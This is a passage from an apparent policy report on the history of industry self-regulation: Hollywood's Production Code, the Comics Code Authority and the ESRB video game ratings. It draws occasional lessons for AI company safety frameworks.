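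New York's censors rejected the film even though Breen had approved it, and Ohio's threatened to do the same. Hays had to persuade them to accept a version with a new moral prologue, because studios would have had little reason to obey Breen if official censors banned films he had approved.

The change in appeals mattered because it gave the decision to people with different interests. The board was made up of company heads in New York, who worried about investors, politicians and the industry as a whole. They were much less likely than fellow producers to take the film-maker's side. Koppes reports that studios seldom appealed to the board and rarely won.

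The $25,000 fine is the best-known part of the new system but probably the least important. The Catholic bishops asked for it, and the board agreed on 3 July without publicity. Maltby calls it "window dressing", since collecting it would probably have broken the antitrust laws and the association never tried. Piepenburg adds that the association's lawyers later recommended dropping it for that reason. The fine was also small by Hollywood standards, since MGM paid eight times as much for the screen rights to a single novel.

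The real penalty was losing access to cinemas. The member companies agreed not to release any film without a seal, and the five largest of them owned the cinemas that mattered most. Estimates of their share vary with what is being counted:

- **All cinemas.** Koppes puts the share of the five companies' chains at about 20 percent. Motion Picture Daily (1934) reported testimony from Abram Myers, a spokesman for independent cinemas, that producers owned, controlled or were affiliated with about 4,000 of some 13,000.
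- **First-run cinemas in major cities.** These showed new films first and charged the highest prices. Piepenburg, citing a 1960 study by Michael Conant, gives the five companies 70 percent.
- **Ticket revenue.** Koppes estimates that the chains took between 50 and 80 percent.

A film without a seal therefore lost most of its likely income. It would also have struggled in smaller cinemas, which chose films partly by how well they had done in their first run. In terms of the earlier worked example, leaving the Code now cost a studio far more than it saved by ignoring Breen.

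Breen's office rejected only 40 of nearly 6,000 submissions between 1935 and 1945, and later approved 13 of the 40. The correspondence suggests that rejections were rare because studios made many changes beforehand and stopped submitting the scripts most likely to fail, not because the office was lenient. By the late 1940s the office had overseen about 95 percent of American films.

### Why the studios agreed

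Historians disagree about why the studios accepted this. Black emphasises the Catholic Church, which had 20 million American members, many of whom lived in big cities and went to the cinema regularly. In April 1934 its bishops announced the Legion of Decency, a campaign in which Catholics signed a pledge to stay away from indecent films. About seven million signed, at a time when several studios were close to ruin.

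The Church organised only one large boycott, in Philadelphia. Maltby cites reports that receipts fell by 40 percent, whereas Koppes puts the loss at 15 to 20 percent, mainly in neighbourhood cinemas. Koppes also doubts that the Church could have sustained a national boycott for long, but the studios had too little money to risk one.

A second explanation is the threat of federal regulation. Nearly forty religious and educational organisations had called for it by the end of 1932. A popular book, *Our Movie-Made Children*, then sensationalised academic research on how films affected the young. Franklin Roosevelt's new government was also preparing to intervene in industry generally. Hays called an emergency board meeting on 5 March 1933, as the banking system was closing down, and argued that only stricter enforcement could keep the federal government out. The board agreed. A studio official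 noticed that the wording of the committee's letters changed from "it is recommended" to "it is inadmissible". This stricter enforcement began a year before the Legion existed, so the boycott cannot explain it.

Maltby accepts that both pressures were real but thinks the studios were mainly protecting block booking and their cinema chains. Giving way on film content would hurt them much less than giving way on trade practices. *More Sinned Against than Sinning* (Maltby, 2003) argues that the companies staged a public act of repentance to separate the moral complaint from the economic one. Critics of block booking had said that it forced small-town cinemas to show indecent films, and this complaint lost much of its force once the films were clean. Bills against block booking still kept coming, and one passed the Senate in 1938 and again in 1940, but the House never voted on it.

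Maltby also shows that the boycott was less of an outside attack than it appeared, because Breen helped Quigley and several priests plan the Legion's campaign while working for the association. They threatened boycotts in cities where one company owned many cinemas, such as Philadelphia, a stronghold of Warner Brothers, the last studio to resist full enforcement. Quigley later said that Hays privately welcomed the campaign, which frightened the studios into accepting what Hays had wanted for years.

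Maltby goes too far in calling the changes of July 1934 "mainly cosmetic". Enforcement had been tightening for three years, and Breen had won most of the internal dispute by March. But ending the jury took the final decision away from Hollywood's producers, and Breen and Quigley had fought hard for that. In Maltby's own chronology, the board met within weeks of the start of the boycott, which suggests that the boycott hastened the decision.

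The dates fit a combination of the three explanations. The federal threat persuaded the company heads in New York that they needed a stricter code, and their trade practices gave them a lot to protect. The boycott then led the last holdout to accept it. Koppes adds that the studios resembled a cartel, except that a member could undercut its rivals with a more daring film instead of a lower price. Once Breen could stop them all from doing this, each studio gave up less by complying.

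### The costs of strict enforcement

The studios prospered under the strict code. Attendance may have returned to 80 million a week by 1936, and it reached about 90 million during the Second World War. Compliance also became easier as writers learned to hint at what they could not show. Breen once told the director Josef von Sternberg, "We can help you make a story about adultery". The code burdened the public and people outside the studio system more than it burdened the studios.

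The ban on depicting sexual relationships between Black and white people lasted until December 1956. The Code also banned "sex perversion", which in practice meant homosexuality, and the association relaxed that rule only in 1961. Breen's office also applied its own political judgement. When the director Fritz Lang proposed a film about lynching, *Fury* (1936), Breen told MGM that the film could not deal with racial prejudice or criticise Southern law officers.

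Several anti-Nazi and anti-fascist projects also failed. In 1933 the Hays Office opposed *The Mad Dog of Europe*, a script about the Nazi persecution of Jews, and no studio made it. In 1936 MGM dropped its adaptation of Sinclair Lewis's *It Can't Happen Here*, a novel about a fascist takeover of the United States, after spending $200,000 on the rights. Black says MGM gave up because Breen demanded so many changes. Maltby treats the cancellation as a business decision by a company that depended on foreign markets. These accounts can both be true, since a studio that feared losing sales abroad could find a censor's objections convenient.

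The office became more cautious about restricting political content after the Department of Justice sued the major studios in July 1938. The government alleged, among other things, that the studios used the Code to keep controversial subjects and innovative competitors off the screen. An internal review then advised Breen's staff to judge whether a film was decent and fair, not whether it was "desirable". Warner Brothers released *Confessions of a Nazi Spy* in 1939. Maltby attributes the change mostly to this legal pressure, which differed from the government threats that had helped to make the Code strict.

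Independent producers complained that Breen's office treated them more harshly than the big studios, and Mary Pickford, a co-owner of United Artists, said so publicly in 1946. Howard Hughes sued the association in the same period, after it withdrew the seal from his western *The Outlaw* over advertisements that dwelt on Jane Russell's body. Hughes said that the large studios had used similar material without being punished, but the court refused to intervene. Piepenburg concludes that the major companies used the Code to restrict independent films. The cinema chains gave them the means to do so, which is one sign of capture. The evidence of unequal treatment is weaker, because it consists mainly of complaints by people who had lost disputes, and nobody seems to have compared how the office treated similar films from large and small producers.

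### The loss of control, 1948 to 1966

In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Paramount Pictures* that the major studios had conspired to fix ticket prices and discriminated against small cinemas. The five companies that owned large cinema chains then separated from them under settlements and court orders. This took about a decade, and MGM's parent company was the last to finish, in 1959. *Comparing Regulatory Models* (Jacobs, 1996) notes a remark in the same ruling that films belong to the press "whose freedom is guaranteed by the First Amendment".

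The Court made this a binding rule in 1952, in *Burstyn v. Wilson*. New York had banned *The Miracle*, a short Italian film about a peasant woman who believes that Saint Joseph has made her pregnant. Joseph Burstyn, a small distributor of foreign films, challenged the ban. The justices unanimously held that the constitutional guarantee of free speech covers films and that a state could not ban one for being "sacrilegious". They did not abolish film censorship, but over the next few years they struck down bans based on other vague standards, such as "immoral".

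Neither case challenged the Production Code, and the major studios did not bring either one. Koppes argues that the studios had never had much interest in overturning *Mutual Film*, because the threat of official censorship helped them keep order among themselves.

United Artists defied the Code in 1953 with Otto Preminger's comedy *The Moon Is Blue*. Its characters talked freely about virginity and seduction, though it contained no nudity or adultery, and Breen refused it a seal. *Censorship and Self-Regulation*, a history of the 1950s controversies, recounts that United Artists temporarily left the association to avoid a fine. The Legion condemned the film, three state boards banned it and many cinemas refused to show it. It still broke box-office records where it played, and United Artists found leaving the association both easy and profitable.

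Geoffrey Shurlock, who succeeded Breen in 1954, responded by approving more. MGM wanted to film *Tea and Sympathy*, a play in which a married woman sleeps with a schoolboy to reassure him after his classmates suspect him of being gay. Shurlock had called the play unfilmable in 1953, but he approved a softened script in August 1955, around the time United Artists announced it would release another Preminger film, about drug addiction, without a seal. The historian Jerold Simmons suspects that Shurlock compromised to keep producers from leaving. The association revised the Code in December 1956 to allow drug addiction and abortion as subjects, within limits.

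The Church still had some power. Shurlock approved *Baby Doll* in 1956, but the Legion condemned it, and some Catholics threatened six-month boycotts of cinemas that showed it. Its director, Elia Kazan, admitted that the campaign hurt and that the film never made a profit. A seal no longer guaranteed protection from the critics it was supposed to satisfy. But the publicity from Catholic condemnation had probably helped *The Miracle*, so the Legion's effect was becoming hard to predict.

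Companies also broke the rules while remaining members of the association in good standing, by releasing films through subsidiaries. Columbia used its subsidiary Kingsley International to distribute the French film *And God Created Woman* (1956) without a seal. In 1966, MGM released Michelangelo Antonioni's *Blowup* without a seal through a company called Premier Productions. An AI framework would have a similar gap if it covered only the models that a company released under its own name.

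The association also granted exceptions. In 1965 the Code's staff refused a seal to *The Pawnbroker*, a drama about a Holocaust survivor, because it showed bare breasts. The producers appealed, and the association approved the film with minor cuts as a "special and unique case" that would set no precedent. Moving appeals away from fellow producers had made the Code stricter in 1934, but it did not keep the Code strict once the companies' leaders saw less to gain from refusing a film. In 1966 the association replaced the list of prohibitions with a much shorter code and began to label some films "Suggested for Mature Audiences".

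### Lost cinemas, lost threat or changed taste

Public demand helps explain the Code's end because it gave studios a reason to break the rules, but it does not explain why breaking them became possible. Attitudes to sex changed after the war, and the popularity of *The Moon Is Blue* shows that the rules no longer matched what many adults would pay to see. But films that tested the Code were also profitable in the early 1930s, and the studios responded to that period by tightening it.

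The loss of the cinemas explains more, because the companies without cinemas were the first to defy the Code. United Artists had no large chain when it released *The Moon Is Blue*, nor did Columbia when it released an unapproved film through a subsidiary. RKO had already separated from its cinemas when it released *The French Line* without a seal at the end of 1953. MGM was slower to give up its chain, and spent three years negotiating over *Tea and Sympathy* rather than release the film unapproved. It did not use a subsidiary to release an unapproved film until 1966, well after the separation. This is an inference from four companies, which also differed in other ways. United Artists, for example, relied on independent producers, who had less reason to care about the industry's reputation. Hughes had also drawn large audiences to *The Outlaw* without a seal in 1946, so the cinemas' control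 was never complete.

The dates make it hard to tell whether the Code weakened because the threat of government censorship receded or because the studios lost their cinemas. *The Moon Is Blue* appeared a year after *Burstyn*, but also five years after *Paramount*. Official censorship declined slowly. Seven state boards were still operating in the early 1950s, and the association counted four in 1965.

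Members of Congress also kept pressing the industry, which gave way mostly on the points they raised. In 1950 Senator Edwin Johnson threatened a federal licensing law after a studio used Ingrid Bergman's affair with Roberto Rossellini to advertise a film. He dropped the matter when the association promised to ban such advertising. In 1955 Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on films and juvenile delinquency, and the 1956 revision of the Code strengthened the language on brutality but relaxed other rules. The studios could evidently still restrain themselves when they faced a particular threat, though these promises burdened them much less than the old restrictions on sex.

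Television complicates all of these explanations. Weekly attendance had halved by the mid-1950s, which made studios desperate to bring people back. But attendance had also collapsed in the early 1930s, and the studios still restored discipline. They owned the first-run cinemas then, and the government could censor films almost as it pleased. By the mid-1950s neither was true. The evidence therefore favours lost enforcement over changed taste, but it doesn't show how much of that loss came from the studios losing their cinemas and how much from court rulings that limited censorship.

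The Code may have been less durable than its reputation suggests. The studios obeyed it for nearly twenty years, but all that time they faced official censors, antitrust suits and bills against block booking. The Code began to weaken within about a year of *Burstyn*, when that pressure had eased and breaking the rules had become profitable.

### The switch to ratings in 1968

The association had considered age ratings in 1959, when Britain and France already used them. Cinema owners objected that they would have to turn away paying teenagers, and the association took no action for several years. Two Supreme Court decisions in April 1968 gave it reason to reconsider. In *Ginsberg v. New York* the Court allowed states to keep sexual material from minors even if adults had a right to buy it. In *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas* it struck down a city's system for classifying films as unsuitable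 for the young, but only because the standards were too vague, which meant that a city with clearer standards could try again.

Jack Valenti, who had become president of the association in 1966, believed that as many as forty local boards were ready to do so. Senator Margaret Chase Smith was also calling for a national classification system. Valenti abolished the Production Code and announced film ratings on 1 November 1968. There were four at first:

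- G, for general audiences;
- M, for mature audiences, which advised parental guidance but admitted everyone;
- R, which admitted children under 16 only with a parent or guardian; and
- X, which excluded children under 16 altogether.

Valenti later gave several reasons for the change, including weaker studios, more independent directors and a shift in public attitudes. Piepenburg thinks the main reason was fear of government. The dates support this view. Directors and audiences had been challenging the Code for fifteen years, but the association acted within seven months of the rulings.

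The film industry's self-regulation also matched the kind of government regulation it faced. When governments could ban a film for everyone, the industry's code restricted what everyone could see. After the courts left governments with little power over films except to protect minors and punish obscenity, the industry adopted a system that mainly restricted minors. AI companies may similarly put most effort into the risks that legislators seem likely to regulate, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

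Ratings were easier for the studios to accept than the old Code because they did not require cuts. The system remained voluntary and still depended on cinemas for enforcement. The studios no longer owned the cinemas, but cinema owners had their own reasons to keep local censors away. Their main association helped run the system, and Piepenburg reports that its members, who account for about 85 percent of American cinemas, will not show unrated films.

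## The Comics Code, 1954 to 2011

Comic book publishers wrote two codes. The first, adopted in 1948, stopped working within two years. The second lasted from 1954 to 2011, long after the political threat that prompted it had faded. By some accounts, no one was still being paid to enforce it by the end.

### The failed code of 1948

In 1948 American publishers were selling about 50 million comics a month, and some communities had begun to restrict the sale of crime and horror comics to children. That July a group of publishers announced an association and a code of six rules. The rules prohibited scenes of sadistic torture, for example, and stories that might inspire readers to imitate a crime. Members could print a seal on their covers.

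The Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) identifies low membership as the problem. Only 12 major publishers joined, and they produced about a third of all comics. Meyerson Strategy's *Scapegoat in Four Colors* (1984) reports that large companies, including National (now DC Comics), Dell and Fawcett, stayed out and said they did not want to provide cover for inferior products. Dell's vice president, Helen Meyer, told the Senate that crime publishers would have used her company "as an umbrella". Newsdealers had no time to read every comic, and they would have seen the same seal on Dell's comics as on crime comics.

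King and Lenox found that a weakly enforced programme in the chemical industry attracted firms that polluted more. Meyer's testimony helps explain why reputable firms may also stay out of such programmes, since Dell declined to join the Comics Code to protect its good name.

Members soon began to leave the association, and by 1950 it could no longer afford to review comics before publication. Its lawyer, Henry Schultz, told the senators that it was "out of business and so is the code". The remaining members kept printing the seal. According to Paul Gravett's *Seal Of Approval*, it appeared on the first dozen issues of *Tales from the Crypt*, a horror comic from William Gaines's company, EC Comics.

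The senators concluded that a code needs clear rules, a public that understands the seal and looks for it, and a well-trained staff who can act independently. They also thought the seal meant little to buyers if too many reputable publishers did not use it.

### The scare of 1954

By spring 1954, crime and horror comics made up about a fifth of the industry's output. Senate investigators summarised one story in which a woman kills her alcoholic husband with an axe, puts the pieces of his body in his liquor bottles and returns the bottles to the bootlegger for a refund.

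Gravett reports that nearly fifty cities passed laws against selling certain comics. Many states considered similar bills but did not pass them, partly because the Supreme Court had struck down a state ban on crime literature in 1948. Comics publishers therefore had more legal protection than film companies had in the early 1930s, when the courts did not yet treat films as speech. But publishers also had to worry about religious and civic groups' threats to boycott shops.

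The campaign's best-known expert was Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist who treated troubled children in Harlem. His book *Seduction of the Innocent*, published that spring, argued that comics taught children to imitate crimes and hardened them to violence. He wanted a law against selling such comics to children and had no interest in an industry code.

A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held hearings in New York in April and June. Senator Kefauver asked Gaines about an EC cover showing a severed head and a bloody axe, and Gaines said it was in good taste for a horror comic. The New York Times reported the testimony on its front page.

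The subcommittee published its findings in March 1955, five months after the publishers adopted their new code. It wrote that it "flatly rejects" government censorship, and noted that crime comics had reappeared in Canada within a few years of a 1949 ban. It also saw no immediate need for a federal law to stop wholesalers from forcing newsdealers to take horror comics along with more popular magazines. It placed the main responsibility on publishers and the 13 national distributors, and called the new code a step in the right direction. The senators warned that "other ways and means" would be found to protect children if the code failed, but did not say what these were.

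The regulatory threat was fairly weak because the senators had already rejected the most obvious way to carry it out. The publishers still kept the code for decades, which the regulatory-threat model can explain only if something else made compliance worthwhile.

The subcommittee also found a conflict of interest at an outside reviewer. The Child Study Association of America evaluated comics for parents while accepting donations from National, and one of its staff was a paid consultant to the company. The senators thought there was reasonable doubt about the association's objectivity and said it should disclose these ties.

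### What Wertham did to the evidence

The Library of Congress opened Wertham's papers to researchers in 2010. Carol Tilley, who studies libraries and comics at the University of Illinois, told Boing Boing (2013) that she went to look for letters from librarians and had little interest in Wertham. By the end of her first day there, she had noticed that his book did not match its sources.

Tilley concluded in a 2012 article that Wertham "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence" (quoted in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wertham, Fredric*). According to a University of Illinois News Bureau report on the article, Wertham's changes included revising children's ages, distorting what they had said and leaving out other possible causes of their behaviour. Tilley also found evidence that Wertham had reported accurately.

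Amy Nyberg, whose history of the code draws on the publishers' own files, considers it unfair to dismiss Wertham as a failed social scientist. She explains that the argument against comics rested on his practice of social psychiatry, which popular articles left out in favour of striking anecdotes. But this does not answer Tilley's criticism that Wertham altered his cases.

Tilley's findings do not show that horror comics were harmless, or that the scare depended on Wertham. Teachers and church groups had been attacking comics for years. The senators knew that experts disagreed about the effects of comics, but argued that children's interests "would not be served by postponing all precautionary measures" until researchers had settled the question.

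That is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it is also a reason to check later whether the precautions were needed. Gaines had urged other publishers to pay for independent research, but they preferred a quick solution. Their code set no date for a review and no procedure for relaxing a rule if the evidence behind it proved false. Tilley published her findings a year after the last companies had dropped the code. An AI company could also base a capability threshold on an alarming result that later proves wrong.

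### How wholesalers enforced the code

The new Comics Magazine Association of America adopted its code on 26 October 1954. The code, which had 41 provisions by Nyberg's count, banned vampires, werewolves and the walking dead, as well as the words "horror" and "terror" in titles (Comics Magazine Association of America, 1954). Good had to triumph over evil in every story, and no comic could encourage disrespect for the police, judges or government officials. The association appointed Charles Murphy, a former New York magistrate, to run the Comics Code Authority, whose staff reviewed each comic before printing. Approved comics carried a seal on the cover.

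The penalty came from wholesalers, who refused to handle most comics without the seal. The Senate Committee on the Judiciary reported that printers sent comics directly to about 950 independent wholesalers and 400 branches of the American News Company, which supplied roughly 100,000 newsdealers. It also reported that a publisher normally had to print at least 300,000 copies of an issue and sell about 65 percent of them to break even. Without the wholesalers, a publisher could not sell that many copies through a few sympathetic shops.

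The senators had thought it impractical to expect 1,350 wholesale businesses to act as censors. The seal largely solved this problem, because wholesalers only had to check the cover for it. It also gave them an answer to local campaigners, who often complained to wholesalers and newsdealers rather than to publishers. The film studios had owned the most important cinemas, but comics publishers relied on wholesalers that mostly belonged to others and had their own reasons to cooperate.

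### EC Comics and its rivals

Gaines at first refused to join the association but gave in when wholesalers would not take comics without the seal. EC dropped its horror and crime titles and tried to replace them with material Murphy would approve.

Some of EC's competitors helped write the rules. The association's president was John Goldwater of Archie Comics, who later claimed to have been its "prime founder", according to The Comics Journal's *John Goldwater, the Comics Code Authority, and Archie*. Archie mostly published humorous stories about teenagers, so a ban on horror hardly affected it, though one of its editors recalled having to raise the necklines in *Katy Keene*, a comic about a fashion model. Gaines believed the rules on titles were aimed at EC's bestsellers, including *The Vault of Horror* and *Crime SuspenStories*.

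There is good reason to suspect capture, but the evidence is circumstantial. The public was complaining about horror and crime comics, so an honest attempt to satisfy critics would have produced similar rules. The code also hurt some of its own members. Harvey had been publishing *Tomb of Terror*, and Atlas, which became Marvel, had several horror titles.

The best-known dispute concerned "Judgment Day", a story that EC had first published in 1953. An astronaut from Earth visits a planet where orange robots discriminate against blue ones, and decides that it is not ready to join a galactic republic. In the last panel the astronaut removes his helmet, and readers see that he is Black. EC wanted to reprint the story in place of one that Murphy's office had rejected. Nyberg records three versions of what followed:

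- **Gaines's account.** The office rejected the story under the rule against ridiculing any race or religion, because the astronaut had sweat on his face. It backed down when Gaines threatened to sue.
- **A second account.** EC never got approval and printed the story with the seal anyway.
- **EC's business manager's account.** Murphy objected to the robots, because he believed on religious grounds that only humans could think.

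These accounts agree only that the office objected to an anti-racist story. If Gaines was right, the office based its objection on a rule against racial ridicule. If the business manager was right, Murphy enforced a belief that appears nowhere in the code. Either was possible because the code also prohibited anything "contrary to the spirit and intent of the Code", which gave the administrator wide discretion.

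Gaines left the association on 25 October 1955 and stopped publishing comic books. He kept *Mad*, which survived because it had become a magazine and the code did not cover magazines.

It is unclear how much the code reduced the number of comics. The senators' rough estimates were 150 titles in 1940, 300 in 1950 and more than 650 in 1953, and a list from spring 1954 contains 676. These figures stop about six months before the code, so they do not show how far the industry shrank afterwards. Nyberg attributes the closure of several other publishers in the 1950s partly to the code, but also to distribution problems and the loss of readers to television. Gravett adds that major distributors collapsed. Some publishers and distributors had also dropped horror titles on their own initiative after the hearings, so the code does not fully explain even the decline of horror comics.

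### Dell, the publisher that stayed out

Dell, the largest publisher in the industry, did not join in 1954 either, and wholesalers continued to carry its comics. In 1953 it claimed to sell 26 million copies a month, which would have been more than a third of the industry total if the Senate's estimate for that year was right.

Dell's size may have protected it, since wholesalers that refused its comics would have lost a large part of their business. But wholesalers made the same exception for Classics Illustrated, which adapted novels and had only a few series. Both companies had a reputation for wholesome comics. Dell also had to satisfy the owners of the characters it licensed, including Disney, who had good reason to protect their image.

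Dell stayed out of the code but published none of the material the code was mainly designed to stop, so it is not a useful example of defection. Its success suggests that wholesalers cared more about avoiding complaints than about membership, and used the seal to judge publishers they did not already trust.

The senators thought the 1948 code had suffered because large, respectable publishers stayed out, and they wondered whether the 1954 code would have the same problem. It worked even though Dell, the largest publisher, did not join. National did join the second time, which must have helped, but the more important difference was probably that wholesalers now refused comics without the seal.

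### Spider-Man and the 1971 revision

In 1971 Marvel published three issues of *The Amazing Spider-Man* without the seal because they dealt with drug abuse. The usual story is that Marvel's editor, Stan Lee, wrote them at the request of a federal health department and published them anyway when the association refused to approve them.

The association's files, as Nyberg reports them, show a less dramatic dispute. The association refused Marvel's request for permission, but reviewed the code as a result. Publishers had drafted a more permissive version by December 1970, and it took effect on 1 February 1971. That day they also held a special meeting to reprimand Marvel, whose representative promised that after these issues it would publish nothing without the seal.

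Goldwater, the publisher of Archie, refused to approve the comic while the regular administrator was ill. He was judging a competitor's work, much as Hollywood producers had once judged each other's films.

The revised code relaxed the rules on crime and allowed horror stories again, but still banned the words "horror" and "terror" from titles. After the Spider-Man dispute, the association added rules on how comics could depict drugs. DC, whose head had criticised Marvel for defying the code, then published a drug story with the seal.

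Marvel suffered almost no consequences for defecting from the code. But it returned after three issues, which suggests that it still valued the seal and did not want to test how long wholesalers would accept comics without it.

### Specialist shops

Wholesalers lost much of their power when publishers found another way to reach readers. From the 1970s, specialist distributors took advance orders from comic shops and supplied them directly. The shops usually could not return unsold copies, so publishers had a better idea of how many to print. These shops did not require the seal, and their number grew from about 200 in 1977 to 500 in 1987, according to figures cited in Deverell's *This isn't a mudhole… It's an operating table*.

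DC used this route in 1984, when the code's reviewers rejected an issue of its horror series *The Saga of the Swamp Thing*. DC published the issue without the seal and soon stopped submitting the series. A DC editor later wrote that direct orders had risen by half in six months. Companies have a reason to boast about sales, and the series had a popular new writer in Alan Moore, so the missing seal may not have attracted any readers. But the series survived without the seal, which it probably could not have done in 1955. DC went on to publish *Watchmen* and *The Dark Knight Returns* without the seal.

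Deverell argues that the code still gave publishers a "paper shield" during the conservative campaigns of the 1980s against rock lyrics and other entertainment. Publishers could point to the approved comics on newsstands while selling more violent and sexual ones in specialist shops. Meyer had feared in 1948 that disreputable publishers would hide behind Dell, but by the 1980s a company could use its own children's comics as cover for its adult ones.

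Some of the new gatekeepers wanted restrictions too. In 1986 the distributor Diamond told publishers to identify the contents of their comics more clearly, and Lone Star, a Texas shop, began requiring a parent's approval before children could buy mature titles. DC introduced a label for comics "suggested for mature readers". Comics companies were moving from bans towards labels, as the film industry had in 1968.

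The association had started discussing another revision in 1982. Archie was content with the 1971 rules, but DC called them an embarrassment and considered dropping the seal. The compromise, adopted in 1989, gave DC the broader guidelines it wanted. The new code still required reviewers to approve any comic that carried the seal before publication, but members could now publish adult comics without the seal if they warned retailers and kept the comics off newsstands (Comics Magazine Association of America, 1989).

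Publishers effectively abandoned the code's central restriction for comics sold in specialist shops but kept it for those sold on newsstands, where they were selling fewer and fewer comics. Many newer companies never joined.

### A seal with hardly any reviewers

Marvel left in 2001 after the reviewers demanded changes to an issue of *X-Force*, and it set up its own ratings. Bleeding Cool's *The Comics Code's Last Executive Director* (2011) attributes the code's decline to a new generation of managers, since Marvel left soon after Joe Quesada became editor-in-chief. New managers may explain the timing, but they could leave without risking many sales because Marvel no longer depended on newsstands. After leaving, Marvel could change its rules without consulting anyone, as an AI company can with its own framework.

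The association's tax returns for 2006 to 2008 show income of about $38,000 a year and expenses of about $44,000. That budget could not have paid for much reviewing. The firm that managed the association received no fee in 2010, although it kept the bank account open and filed the tax returns.

Nyberg reports that only DC and Archie still printed the seal by 2011, but her short history of the code doesn't give the number of comics reviewed in its last years. Other accounts conflict on whether review continued after 2009. The Beat's *So now who owns the Comics Code's historical archives?* reports on an investigation that found no evidence of a functioning association after that year. DC maintained that it had submitted comics until December 2010, but did not explain who received them. According to The Comics Journal, Holly Munter Koenig, an employee of the management firm, kept looking at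 DC's comics in her own time throughout 2010.

At most, then, one unpaid person was checking one publisher's comics. Some approved comics would never have passed under the old system, so Joe Field, a retailer, suspected that a company only had to pay its dues to use the seal. Archie had not submitted anything for a year or more. Publishers were putting a seal on comics that nobody had reviewed, as they had in the early 1950s.

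They had little reason to stop. The dues were small, and Archie's president said the code hardly affected the kind of comics the company published. The code's final years are therefore poor evidence of durability, since it no longer prevented these companies from doing anything they wanted. Its record from 1955 to the early 1980s is more impressive. Publishers mostly obeyed it for comics sold on newsstands long after the Senate had lost interest, because wholesalers kept asking for the seal.

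DC announced in January 2011 that it would replace the seal with its own ratings, and Archie followed a day later. Archie had decided to leave some time earlier but waited for DC to go first.

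## Video game ratings since 1994

Film studios and comics publishers banned content first and turned to labels decades later. American video game companies started with labels in 1994 and have kept them, although most of the threat that prompted them has gone.

### The hearings of 1993 and 1994

Two games caused most of the alarm. In *Mortal Kombat*, a fighting game that reached home consoles in September 1993, the winner could rip out the loser's heart or pull off his head. *Night Trap* used filmed actors, and the player had to protect young women from hooded men who drained their blood. At a Senate hearing, Byron Dorgan described it as "an effort to trap and kill women". The games historian Jimmy Maher corrects this mistake in his edited transcript, *The Ratings Game, Part 2* (2021).

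Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl led that hearing on 9 December 1993. Lieberman called a rating system the least the industry could do, and would have preferred companies to remove the worst violence and sex. He also wanted manufacturers to penalise shops that sold games to children below the stated age. Kohl pointed out that Sega and Nintendo together controlled 90 percent of the market, so ratings would come quickly if both companies wanted them.

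On 3 February 1994 Lieberman introduced the *Video Game Rating Act of 1994* (U.S. Senate, 1994), which would have given the industry a year to develop voluntary ratings with help from a five-member commission. After that, the commission could have required manufacturers and sellers to tell buyers about violence and sex in games. It would have closed early if the industry's own ratings were good enough.

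The bill gave the commission no power to ban a game. Game companies answered the threat of compulsory labels with voluntary ones, as film studios had in 1968. The bill also exempted talks about ratings from antitrust law, but not any agreement that led to a boycott, roughly the method film studios had used to enforce the Production Code.

### One system for rival companies

Since 1993, a board chaired by the psychologist Arthur Pober had already been sorting games for Sega's consoles into three age groups. Sega still had to face the hearing, perhaps because politicians were complaining about the whole industry. Maher recounts in *The Ratings Game, Part 3* (2021) that Sega was happy to let everyone use its rating system, but Nintendo would not adopt anything its main rival had created.

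The film industry's association offered to rate games too. Jack Heistand, an Electronic Arts executive who led the negotiations, saw a possible conflict of interest, since the association answered to film studios that competed with games for people's time. The game companies instead built a new system and hired Pober to run it, according to *Part 3* of an oral history that the ESRB commissioned (Harris, 2019).

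The game companies nearly failed to agree on a rating system. At a trade show in January 1994, some publishers wanted to defy the senators' threat to legislate because they doubted that a law would be constitutional. Heistand then met separately with five console makers and one other large publisher. This group knew it could impose ratings on everyone else, because nobody could publish a game for the console makers' machines without a licence.

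At a third hearing, in July, Lieberman said the senators would drop their bill once the ratings were in use (Supermarket News, *Rating system gets 2 senators votes*). The ESRB opened on 16 September, nine months after the first hearing. Don James of Nintendo remembers no formal end to the threat of legislation, and says it "slowly sort of just ebbed away" (Harris, 2020, *Part 4*).

Computer games are a useful comparison because their publishers faced pressure from the same senators but did not need anyone's licence to release a game. Their trade body set up a rival scheme based on a questionnaire that publishers completed themselves. The scheme had no age groups, and it gave *Doom*, a game of almost continuous shooting, only three out of four for violence because the monsters were trying to kill the player.

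The senators criticised this plan but called no more hearings. Maher reports that ratings appeared on all new console games that winter, but many computer games carried no label from either scheme over the next five years. Computer games made up at most 15 percent of the market, so politicians may have cared less about them. Even so, the difference suggests a threat from Congress was not enough without a gatekeeper to enforce the ratings.

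### How the ESRB rates a game

The ESRB is a non-profit body set up by the industry's trade association, now called the Entertainment Software Association. For a boxed game, ESRB's *Ratings Process* and Harris (2020), in *Part 6*, describe these steps:

1. The publisher pays a fee and answers a long questionnaire about violence, sex, language, gambling and other relevant content.
2. It submits a video of typical play and the most extreme scenes, shown in context. It must also disclose relevant content that is on the disc but that players cannot normally reach.
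3. At least three trained raters watch the video. The ESRB keeps their names secret and forbids them to have ties to the industry. Each one writes down a rating before they discuss the game, so that nobody simply goes along with the others.
4. Staff compare the raters' recommendation with past ratings of similar games. They can overrule the raters but say they rarely do.
5. The publisher accepts the rating, or changes the game and submits it again.
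6. After release, testers may play the game, usually for four or five hours, to check that the publisher left nothing out.

ESRB raters do not play the games they rate because, as ESRB president Patricia Vance told Congress, many games last more than 50 hours and are still unfinished when publishers submit them (Vance 2006, *Testimony of ESRB President Patricia Vance*). The rating therefore depends on what the publisher chooses to show. Vance also said that publishers can appeal a rating to a board of publishers, retailers and other professionals. This board resembles the jury of producers that weakened the Production Code before 1934, although nobody seems to have published figures on how often it overturns a rating.

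Downloaded games go through a much quicker process. The developer fills in a free questionnaire, and software assigns the rating. The ESRB can test the game later and correct the rating. Axios' *Video game ratings chief reflects on her wild, 20-year ride* (2022) reports that the board assigned just under 1,300 ratings a year in 2002 and nearly 320,000 in the year to October 2022. Almost all ESRB ratings now come from a questionnaire, a method the senators objected to in 1994.

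If a publisher of a boxed game hides content, the ESRB can make the publisher withdraw advertisements, put new stickers on boxes or recall the game. It can also impose penalty points, fine the publisher up to $1 million or stop rating its games. As of October 2022, it had never imposed the $1 million fine. Refusing to rate a publisher's games would probably hurt the publisher far more, because it would shut the publisher out of the console market. For downloads, the ESRB mostly relies on changing the displayed rating.

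### Why shops rarely sell unrated games

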